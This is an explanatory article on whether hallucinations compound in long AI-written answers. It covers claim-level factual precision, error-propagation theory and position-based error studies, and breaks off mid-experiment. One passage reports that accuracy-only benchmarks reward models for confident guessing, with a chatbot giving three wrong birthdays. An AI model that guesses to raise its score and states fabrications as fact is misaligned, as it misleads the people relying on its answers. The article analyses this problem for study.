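# Do Factual Errors Compound in Longer AI-Written Text, and Can Self-Consistency Checks Catch Them?

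## How long answers are generated and how their errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for biographies, summaries and research reports that can be thousands of words long. The answers read smoothly and are usually mostly true, but they also contain false statements, such as a wrong birth year, an award that nobody gave or a book that doesn't exist. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations.

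Each sentence a model writes depends on the sentences before it, so a false statement early in an answer could make other false statements more likely later. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. A related practical question is whether people can detect false statements without looking them up, by having the model answer the same prompt again or answer questions about its draft.

### Writing one token at a time

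Language models work in tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes these as pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Very common sequences and important words such as numbers typically get their own token. A model builds everything it writes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

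*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop that generates an answer. The model takes all the text so far, called the context, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder picks one token, the program appends it to the context, and the loop repeats. The context therefore holds the user's request, any documents that came with it, and every token of the answer so far.

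The simplest decoder is greedy: it always takes the most probable token. Most chatbots have instead used sampling, in which the decoder draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

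with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work this out for a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Token | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| D | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and near zero, decoding is almost greedy. A high temperature shifts probability towards less likely tokens. Temperature never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so systems usually exclude the least likely tokens as well. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

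Now take an invented case. Marta Ellingrud is a polar explorer who never existed. Asked for her biography, a model writes:

> Marta Ellingrud was a polar explorer. She was born in 1874. She led an expedition to Spitsbergen. She won the Halvorsen Medal. In her speech on receiving the medal, she thanked her crew.

Suppose an encyclopedia confirms her profession and the expedition, gives her birth year as 1871, and doesn't mention a medal because there was none.

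If the four tokens in the table were candidate birth years, the model at temperature 1 would write the most likely year about 64 percent of the time and one of the others the rest of the time. Whichever year it draws stays in the context, as does the sentence about the medal. When the model writes its fifth sentence, the context contains a prize, and nothing in the loop marks that prize as false. A speech naturally follows a prize, and would have been very unlikely if the fourth sentence had been about a shipwreck.

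The tutorial *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the strongest version of the argument that errors compound. If each token has a 3 percent chance of being implausible, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token. That arithmetic is right, but the tutorial also assumes that one such token is enough to derail the rest of the answer, because the model builds on it. An implausible token may be no worse than an odd adjective, and even a false date need not affect the sentences after it.

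Turning off random sampling does not remove false statements. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, in all its experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and still found errors in the biographies. If the most probable birth year is wrong, greedy decoding will produce it every time.

Some recent models no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the setting. Many recent models also write long reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training models to try different strategies in that reasoning and to recognise their mistakes. Users of Claude Opus 5.5 cannot switch the reasoning off, according to Anthropic's *What's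 new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Models generate the reasoning in the same token-by-token loop, so an error can start there too, but it also gives them a chance to drop a bad claim before the reader sees it.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A fabrication is a specific claim that a model states as fact and that is false or has no source. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change from one run to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Fabrications also include errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, which Farquhar and colleagues treat separately.

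Counting fabrications in a long answer requires a unit smaller than a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences carried 4.4 pieces of information on average and that about 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The paper used the atomic claim, which it calls an atomic fact, a short statement that conveys one piece of information. An answer's factual precision is the share of its atomic claims that a chosen reference source supports.

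Their procedure has become the standard one:

1. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a public database, all with Wikipedia pages, spread over five levels of fame and four world regions.
2. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, and set aside the cases where the model declined to answer.
3. A language model split each biography into atomic claims, and human annotators corrected the splits.
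4. Other annotators checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
5. The supported claims, divided by all the claims, gave the score for one biography. The average over all answered prompts gave the score for the model.

Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, and each cost about $4 to check. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent.

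The "irrelevant" label matters more than its name suggests. Annotators used it for text that had nothing to do with the person, and also for claims that expand on an earlier unsupported claim. In a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, for example, the annotators found no support for her appearance in a particular television programme. They then marked the claim that the programme is a television show as irrelevant, although it is true. Such claims earn no credit but stay in the total. For Ellingrud the labels come out like this:

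| Claim | Encyclopedia | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was a polar explorer | Agrees | Supported |
| She was born in 1874 | Gives 1871 | Not supported |
| She led an expedition to Spitsbergen | Agrees | Supported |
| She won the Halvorsen Medal | No such medal | Not supported |
| She thanked her crew in her speech on receiving it | No such medal, so no speech | Irrelevant |

Her biography has a factual precision of 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. Leaving the speech out of the total would raise it to 2 out of 4. The score would still be 40 percent if the last three errors were unrelated, so factual precision alone cannot show whether one error led to another.

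The method has other weaknesses. Wikipedia is incomplete. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for 3. The method also checks each claim separately, so it can miss when a paragraph confuses two people. Wikipedia has two Dick Hanleys, one from American football and one a swimmer, and *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about both and still scores 100 percent. Most researchers now use a language model to do the checking because it is far cheaper, but in one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, three such checkers agreed with people on 70 to 89 percent of claims.

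Precision also doesn't measure how much an answer contains. A model that wrote only "Marta Ellingrud was a polar explorer" would score 100 percent. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines precision with recall, defined as the number of supported claims divided by a desired number K, capped at 1. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. With K set at 5, the one-sentence answer has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 20 percent, for a combined score of 33 percent. The flawed five-sentence biography ranks higher, with 40 percent on both measures and combined, though some readers would prefer the shorter, accurate answer.

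Declining to answer distorts comparisons in a similar way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a set of short factual questions. Their accuracy was nearly equal, at 22 and 24 percent, but the first was wrong on 26 percent of the questions and the second on 75 percent, because the first declined to answer about half of them.

Newer models do much better on the 2023 prompts. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that gpt-5-thinking got 3.7 percent of claims wrong without web access, while the older o3 got 24.2 percent wrong. With web access, the rates fell to 1.0 and 5.7 percent, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The comparison with 2023 is loose because people scored the earlier answers using only Wikipedia.

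### Scoring a detector

Factual precision grades answers, so methods for catching fabrications need a different measure, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector gives each claim a trust score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.0.

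Suppose a detector gives Ellingrud's profession a score of 0.9, her birth year 0.7, the expedition 0.6, the medal 0.3 and the speech 0.2. Only the profession and the expedition are true, so there are six ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim scores higher in every pair except the expedition and the birth year, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the claims are ranked, so it doesn't show which score to use as the cutoff for deleting claims. With this detector, any cutoff would keep the false birth year, delete the true expedition, or do both.

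### What "errors compound" can mean

The phrase covers three claims of very different strength.

In the mildest sense of compounding, longer answers contain more errors, even if every claim carries the same risk. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a biography of ten claims has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a biography of forty has an 87 percent chance. This is why published error rates for the same model can look worse when they count answers rather than claims. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 got 12.7 percent of its claims wrong, but 22.0 percent of its answers contained a major error. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports a similar gap from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Individual claims were about 23 percent more likely to be right than the previous model's, but the chance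 of any mistake in an answer fell by only 3 percent because the newer model made more claims per answer.

A stronger hypothesis is that the error rate rises over the course of an answer, so that the fortieth claim is more likely to be false than the fourth. Extra length alone cannot cause the rate to rise.

The strongest claim about compounding is that one error causes another, as when a false claim about a medal leads to a false claim about a speech. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long research tasks, defines this kind of error as one that an earlier error supports or gives rise to. This is also called snowballing or self-conditioning. In the typical case of snowballing, according to *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a model commits itself early and then fluently defends a statement it could recognise as false in isolation.

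An error rate that rises over the course of an answer does not establish that earlier errors cause later ones. Earlier errors could also cause later ones without the rate rising steadily. If each false claim makes only the next one a little likelier to be false, the rate climbs over the first few claims and then levels off. Clustering of errors is also weak evidence, because a model with little information about a person will get many things wrong about that person, whatever it wrote first. *It's All Training* (2026), which applies the FActScore procedure to 500 Wikipedia subjects, computes its margins of error by subject because claims about one subject tend to be right or wrong together.

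Zhao and colleagues name three possible causes of a rising error rate. Error propagation is the process just described. Long context means that a model loses accuracy simply because it has more text to take into account, whether that text is true or false. Facts exhaustion means that the model gives its most reliable knowledge first, then fills the remaining length with less reliable details. Ellingrud's speech looks like error propagation. Her medal could be facts exhaustion, since the model added it after covering her profession and the expedition. The wrong birth year appears in the second sentence, too early for any of the three causes, and the model probably just lacked the correct date.

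The remedies also differ. Correcting one early fabrication prevents several later ones if propagation is the main cause. If the model is instead running out of facts, correcting the early text does little for the rest, and a shorter answer or a search engine would help more. Zhao and colleagues tested all three causes and attributed most of the decline to facts exhaustion, whereas *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports that replacing the first error in an answer about an obscure subject halved the number of later errors, even when the replacement was also false.

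## What theory predicts about errors that build up

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, made the best-known argument that long AI-written texts must go wrong. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that every new token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If those chances are independent, the probability that the text is still inside the set falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

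### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

Let e be the chance of an error at each step and n the number of steps. The chance that the whole text is free of errors is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

The steps can be tokens or claims. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with 50 claims has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 200 claims has less than a 2 percent chance. This is compounding in its mildest sense, because the error rate stays at 2 percent and only the number of claims grows.

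The formula people cite to show that errors compound assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't model a false claim causing later ones. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". If errors cluster in certain answers, the formula also underestimates how many answers are flawless. Suppose nine answers in ten contain no errors, and the tenth, about an obscure person, gets 20 percent of its claims wrong. The average error rate is still 2 percent, but about 90 percent of answers are flawless, whether they contain 50 claims or 200.

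*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points to two more assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every position and that the model never recovers from an error. Whether the model can recover matters a great deal for LeCun's stronger conclusion that the chance of a nonsensical answer rises exponentially with length. It matters little if the standard is an error-free text, because a wrong birth year in the second sentence already fails that standard.

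Models can sometimes recover from errors. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer and then revise it, so more text can make the final answer more likely to be right. Another replied that long generated texts drift away from anything in the training data, leaving the model with few examples of how to continue. Another point in the discussion was that models can learn to carry on after small grammatical slips because the internet is full of such slips followed by correct text, but finished scientific papers rarely show corrections. Biographies probably resemble the papers, since encyclopedia entries rarely state a fact and then retract it.

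Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that software wrapped around a model could help it recover from an error by detecting the error, backing up and trying a different continuation. This works well for mathematical proofs, where a program can reject an invalid step, but a program would have to look up a birth year to know that it was false.

### Errors at a few decisive tokens

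Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry almost no risk. In a sentence about Marta Ellingrud's expedition, grammar nearly settles the word "to", while the destination after it depends on knowledge. They call tokens of the riskier sort key tokens. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, each with error rate e₁, and the others have a much lower error rate e₂, then

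P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e₂ to approach zero as context builds up, which leaves k in control. Take a 400-token answer with 20 key tokens, a 2 percent risk at each and no risk elsewhere. It has a 67 percent chance of being flawless. What happens in an answer four times as long depends on how many key tokens the extra length brings:

| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 1,600 tokens | Chance of no errors |
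|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 80 | 20% |
| With the square root of length | 40 | 45% |
| None, because the number has reached a ceiling | 20 | 67% |

Arbuzov and colleagues favour slow growth or a ceiling, but they haven't measured it, and they describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation". Some of their own evidence counts against this view. They cite a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text are key tokens, and they expect that share to be stable. If it is, doubling the text doubles the number of key tokens, k, so the decay is still exponential, only slower. They also count factual claims among the key tokens, and a biography with forty claims has about twice as many of those as one with twenty. Their objection is more convincing for a long essay that elaborates a few commitments than for a long list of facts.

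Errors do propagate in their account, because after a mistake at a key token, the model continues with text that fits the mistake. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens with yes-or-no questions. The model usually commits to an answer in its first word, before working anything out, and then writes a justification to match. For example, after wrongly answering that 9677 is not prime, GPT-4 offered the false factorisation 13 × 745. When asked separately, it recognised that 13 is not a factor.

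### Exposure bias and imitation learning

During training, a language model predicts each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it, but when it answers a question, it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model has just made up a fact, such as a medal someone never won, it is continuing a text unlike those it trained on, so its next prediction may be worse.

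The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive only from recordings of a good driver never sees what to do with two wheels on the grass. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the program's average chance of a mistake in situations that the expert gets into, and T the number of steps. Over T steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most Tε. A program that never recovers can then make a mistake at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected total is therefore at most

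T × Tε = T²ε

so doubling the length can quadruple the number of mistakes. If a mistake has only limited consequences, adding at most u to the total cost, the bound becomes uTε, and doubling the length only doubles it. For this better bound, ε has to hold in the situations that the program itself creates. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, therefore lets the program act, asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and trains it again on the answers.

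*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applied these bounds to text. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was given the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued each to a length of up to 512 tokens. A version of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. Greedy decoding produced 61 percent more error than the same model would have made without accumulation, while sampling at a temperature of 1.2 produced 25 percent more.

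Their error measure is the gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token, so it does not count false statements. The greedy continuation of a passage about the American Civil War kept repeating one sentence about a blockade, which is the kind of failure the measure detects. The continuation at temperature 1.2 was more varied and coherent, but it said General Grant was arrested at an invented "Battle of Camp Amish". A method that reduces exposure bias can still produce many fabrications.

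Later theory has also weakened the case for quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed the logarithmic loss, which language models are trained to minimise, and assumed that the model can represent the expert exactly. Under further conditions, the total error then grows only in proportion to length, or doesn't depend on length if the score for a whole sequence has a fixed range. Real models probably don't meet the assumption, since none can represent all human writing exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that without it, next-token training can select a model whose error grows with length, even if the best available model is close to the target. Theory therefore allows errors to accumulate in real models but doesn't establish that they do.

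### A model with two error rates

A simple model makes the effect of propagation on false claims easier to see. Let p be the chance that a claim is false when the claim before it is true, and q the chance when the claim before it is false. Propagation means that q is larger than p. If rᵢ is the chance that claim i is false, then

rᵢ₊₁ = p(1 − rᵢ) + q·rᵢ

The rate stops changing when rᵢ₊₁ equals rᵢ. Solving for that value gives the long-run error rate:

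r = p / (1 − q + p)

With p at 10 percent and q at 20 percent, the long-run rate is 11.1 percent. Raising q to 60 percent lifts it to 20 percent. The gap between the current rate and the long-run rate shrinks by a factor of q − p with every claim, so the rate usually gets there quickly. These are the error rates by position when p is 10 percent and the first claim has no false claim before it:

| q | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 5 | Claim 10 | Claim 40 |
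|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 19.4% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 18.5% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 53.5% | 66.6% |

Dependence raises the error rate to a plateau, and the rise lasts for most of a long answer only when q is close to 100 percent. Measured values of q are much lower. *Reliability Scales Inversely* reports that q is 1.08 to 1.71 times p, whereas the 60 percent row assumes that it is six times p.

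Propagation can still add many false claims before the plateau. A forty-claim answer contains four false claims on average if errors are independent, and almost eight if q is 60 percent. The chance of a flawless answer is 1.5 percent in both cases, because q has no effect until the first error. The (1 − e)ⁿ formula therefore gives the same result whether or not a model's errors snowball.

The quadratic bound is consistent with the two-state model. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the number of mistakes grows with the square of length, and its formula is exactly what the two-state model gives when p is ε and q is 1 − ε. The error rate in that example levels off at one half, so the total number of mistakes grows quadratically at first and then in proportion to length.

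The plateau depends on the assumption that only the previous claim affects the risk of error in the next one. But a false claim about a medal stays in the context, and the model may return to it thirty sentences later. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 2 percent and every false claim so far adds 5 percentage points. The average error rate then rises at an increasing pace, from about 3 percent at the tenth claim to 5 percent at the twentieth and 13 percent at the fortieth.

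Length might also raise the risk of error when everything in the context is true. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied repetitive tasks with exact answers, such as arithmetic. They argue that tiny errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the chance of a perfect result on such tasks falls faster than (1 − e)ⁿ. The paper models this as errors at different positions reinforcing one another. But no earlier visible error can cause the first one, so the risk per step must already be higher in longer tasks before any visible error occurs. It is unclear whether biographies behave the same way, since they don't require the model to repeat one exact operation.

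### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

A rival account is that errors originate in training, before the answer begins. Nothing about an explorer's name or career determines her birth year, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that such facts lead to errors even when the training text contains no mistakes.

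Kalai and Vempala's argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, in which the share of observations that have appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birth years in the training text appear exactly once, then about a fifth of those in fresh text of the same kind will be absent from the training text. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a 30 percent probability are true about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Such a model must give roughly a fifth of its probability to birth years that were absent from its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so it will generate false birth years at a rate close to one fifth. Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, which follow from a rule.

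The predicted direction is more trustworthy than the exact number. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the set of statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala need an extra assumption about how probable different facts are to avoid this. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation and found that its coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data. A badly calibrated model can also hallucinate less than the bound predicts, for instance if it gives almost no probability to anything it hasn't seen.

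Later training could teach models to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that common tests discourage this. A test that measures only accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of guessing a birth year correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only above 50 percent confidence. OpenAI illustrates the resulting behaviour with a widely used chatbot that gave three different wrong dates when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the paper.

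In this account, a fact's position in the text does not affect how likely it is to be wrong. A birth year the model never learned is as likely to be wrong in the second sentence as in the fortieth. The error rate rises only through facts exhaustion, the cause that Zhao and colleagues favoured based on their experiments.

Rare facts can also look like propagation. In the earlier example, one answer in ten had an error rate of 20 percent and the others had no errors. Across all the answers, a claim is false 20 percent of the time after a false claim and less than 2 percent of the time after a true one, although no error causes another. Researchers who pool many subjects to estimate p and q will therefore find dependence even where there is no propagation.

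### What each account predicts about position

The accounts make different predictions about the error rate over the course of an answer, and about what happens if someone corrects an early false claim and lets the model continue:

| Account | Error rate by position | Effect of correcting an early false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Flat | None |
| Each claim depends on the one before | Rises over the first few claims, then levels off | Helps the next few claims, then fades |
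| Every false claim so far adds risk | Keeps rising, increasingly fast | Helps all later claims |
| Long context | Rises even when all earlier claims are true | None |
| Rare facts in no particular order | Flat, but higher for obscure subjects | None |
| Best-known facts first | Keeps rising as the model runs out of facts it knows well | None |

The measured error rate can stay nearly flat even when propagation is strong. Suppose p is 10 percent, q is 60 percent, and a researcher divides forty-claim answers into fifths. The error rate would be 17.5 percent in the first fifth and 20 percent in each of the others. A small study could easily miss that difference, even though propagation has almost doubled the number of false claims. Correcting false claims reveals propagation more clearly. In the two-state model, each correction prevents (q − p) / (1 − q + p) later false claims on average. With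 p still at 10 percent, that is one claim when q is 60 percent and about a ninth of a claim when q is 20 percent.

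## Error rates by position in the text

The simplest way to look for compounding is to check every claim in ordinary AI-written answers and see where the false ones fall. Most researchers who have done this found more errors later in the text. The size of the increase varies widely, and one study from March 2026 found no increase. Even a clear increase has several possible causes.

### Early studies

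Min and colleagues noticed in 2023 that later parts of the biographies they checked were less accurate than earlier parts. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues measured this decline in *Know When To Stop* (2024). They use "semantic drift" to mean that a model starts with true claims and at some point switches to false ones.

Their drift score describes how cleanly a text divides into a true part and a false part. For a text of N claims, it is the highest value, over all possible split points k, of

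½ × (share of the first k claims that are supported + share of the other N − k claims that are unsupported)

The drift point is the split that gives the highest value. A text scores 1 if all its true claims come before all its false ones.

Spataru and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 70B write biographies of 500 people. The average drift score was 0.78. The other models they tested, including GPT-4, all scored between 0.76 and 0.80, although the models' factual precision ranged from 25 to 54 percent.

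The score makes the division look cleaner than it is. Marta Ellingrud's five claims are true, false, true, false and false, if the speech counts as false. Splitting after the first claim gives 0.875, which beats the 0.83 for splitting after the expedition, even though it puts the true expedition claim on the mostly false side. Because the score keeps the best split, a text that opens with one true claim and is mostly wrong afterwards always scores well. Still, 45 percent of the Llama biographies stayed above 0.75 when at least three claims were required on each side of the split. When the researchers shuffled the labels within high-scoring biographies, the shuffled versions matched the original score less than 2 percent of the time on average. Shuffling also breaks up clusters of errors, so part of that difference may come from errors being clustered rather than coming last.

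Drift usually started early. In 37 percent of the biographies the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7 percent contained ten true claims before the first false one. Longer biographies did not have higher drift scores. The model seems to have a few basic facts about a person and to make errors once it runs out of them, rather than accumulating errors slowly. Some biographies went wrong only near the end. One about the actor Matthew Perry ended with the false claim that he studied at the University of Southern California and joined a fraternity there. Perry had only planned to enrol, and the same phrase about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page, so the model may have taken the detail from text about his father.

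Shorter biographies were more accurate. If Llama 2 had stopped at each drift point, its factual precision would have risen from 45 to 82 percent. This would have removed 92 percent of the unsupported claims, but also 58 percent of the supported ones. Finding the drift point also requires checking the claims first. A practical rule, which stopped a biography once its sentences agreed much less with three other samples, reached 68 percent precision, with 13 claims per biography instead of 44. Stopping early would improve precision whether errors propagate or the model runs out of facts.

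Spataru and colleagues also tried to correct the model's drift by letting it query a separate question-answering system. Precision stayed at 44 percent with one question per biography and reached 54 percent with unlimited questions. But with unlimited questions the biographies shrank to 19 claims, and other methods did about 10 points better at that length. The researchers mainly blame the model's poor handling of wrong answers from the other system, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether correct information would have stopped the drift.

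Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, found that factuality declined in later sentences across GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mistral. They also had each model judge individual claims from its own answers. The number of unsupported claims could rise even where these judgements hardly changed. This counts slightly against facts exhaustion, because if later claims came only from weaker knowledge, the judgements should probably have become worse too.

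### A study of eleven models

The most detailed data come from *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 paper by Kushal Chakrabarti. It covers 11 models with downloadable weights, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in three families: Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. The models answered prompts from three benchmarks:

- FActScore, with biographies of 64 people
- LongFact++, with open-ended questions on 401 topics
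- WildHallucinations, with 48 subjects that came up in real conversations with chatbots, half of which have no Wikipedia page

Anthropic's model Claude split the answers into claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. It searched the web to check claims from the first two benchmarks and used a fixed set of web pages for the third.

Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to the labels for each model and benchmark. If P is the chance that a claim is supported, the curve is

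ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × position + u

where position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end. The term u gives each answer its own baseline. An answer about an obscure subject can therefore have a high error rate throughout without making the curve steeper. The paper reports the error rate at the start and the relative rise by the end, and multiplying them out gives approximate error rates at the end. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++:

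| Model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Error rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | about 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | about 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | about 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | about 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | about 28% |

The rates describe an answer with a typical baseline, so they differ from simple averages. Across all of Qwen3-32B's answers, 25 percent of claims were unsupported.

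The error rate rose significantly later in the answer in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. On WildHallucinations, the rise was significant for 10 of the 11 models on subjects with a Wikipedia page and for 6 of 11 on subjects without one, so the rise is not confined to obscure subjects. The answers were fairly short. The Qwen3 biographies averaged only 5 to 8 claims, far fewer than in the original FActScore study, so the end of an answer was often its seventh or eighth claim.

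Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the relative rise in error rate over an answer tends to grow with model size. The absolute figures don't support that wording. Qwen3-32B had the lowest error rate of the six models at both the start and the end of the answer, and its rate at the end was lower than the two smallest models' rates at the start. The rise was about 9 percentage points for the smallest model, 23 for the 4B model and 17 for the largest.

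The paper's finding that the relative rise in error rate grows up to 39-fold with model size comes from the biographies, where the rise was 6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 230 percent for Qwen3-32B. But the small model already got 90 percent of its claims wrong at the start, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11 percent. The large model's share of unsupported claims rose from about 14 percent to about 45 percent. Larger models seem to start out much more accurate and lose part of that advantage as they write.

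### How often one unsupported claim follows another

Chakrabarti also counted what came directly after each claim in the LongFact++ answers. To reduce the influence of topics that a model knew either perfectly or not at all, the main comparison includes only answers with at least one supported and one unsupported claim:

| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
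|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio grows with model size, which the paper presents as evidence of stronger snowballing in larger models. But the difference between the two percentages stays at 20 or 21 points from the 1.7B model upwards, and the ratio grows because errors after a supported claim become rarer. Random sampling does not explain the pattern, because the ratio stayed above 1 with greedy decoding in a smaller test on 32 prompts.

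Some of the difference surely comes from the topics. When Chakrabarti included all answers, the ratio for Qwen3-8B was 2.85 instead of 1.71. Even the narrower comparison mixes answers with a single unsupported claim and answers that are almost entirely wrong, and pairs of unsupported claims come mostly from the second group. But leaving out answers that were entirely wrong may hide some of the worst snowballing.

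Checkers can also create runs of errors by splitting one mistake into several claims. In an example from Spataru and colleagues, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea called the mixtape *Ignorant Art* her debut album. The checker turned that mistake into three unsupported claims: that she has a debut album called *Ignorant Art*, that *Ignorant Art* is a debut album, and that it is an album. If Claude split claims similarly, some of the pairs in the table are one error counted twice.

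Even if the whole difference for Qwen3-8B were causal, the error rate in the two-state model, where only the previous claim matters, would rise from 29 percent for the first claim to 35 percent for the second and level off at about 37 percent from the fourth onwards. The measured rate in the biographies rose roughly in a straight line. Either errors affect claims well beyond the next one, or something other than propagation raises the error rate.

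### Steering a model with a stronger one

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti had a larger model from the same family follow along while a smaller one wrote. For every token x that the smaller model might write next, the program compared the two models' probabilities:

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x)

Here p is the smaller model's probability and r the larger model's. If the smaller model gives the birth year 1874 a 30 percent chance and the larger one gives it 1 percent, δ is ln 30, or about 3.4. The average of δ measures how much the models disagree overall. Its variance, which the paper calls risk, measures how uneven the disagreement is. When the variance is high, chance determines whether the token drawn is also likely under the larger model or very improbable under it.

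The experiment worked as follows:

1. The smaller model wrote an answer in the normal way, as a control.
2. It wrote the answer again. This time the program watched for places where the larger model strongly preferred a token that the smaller one underrated.
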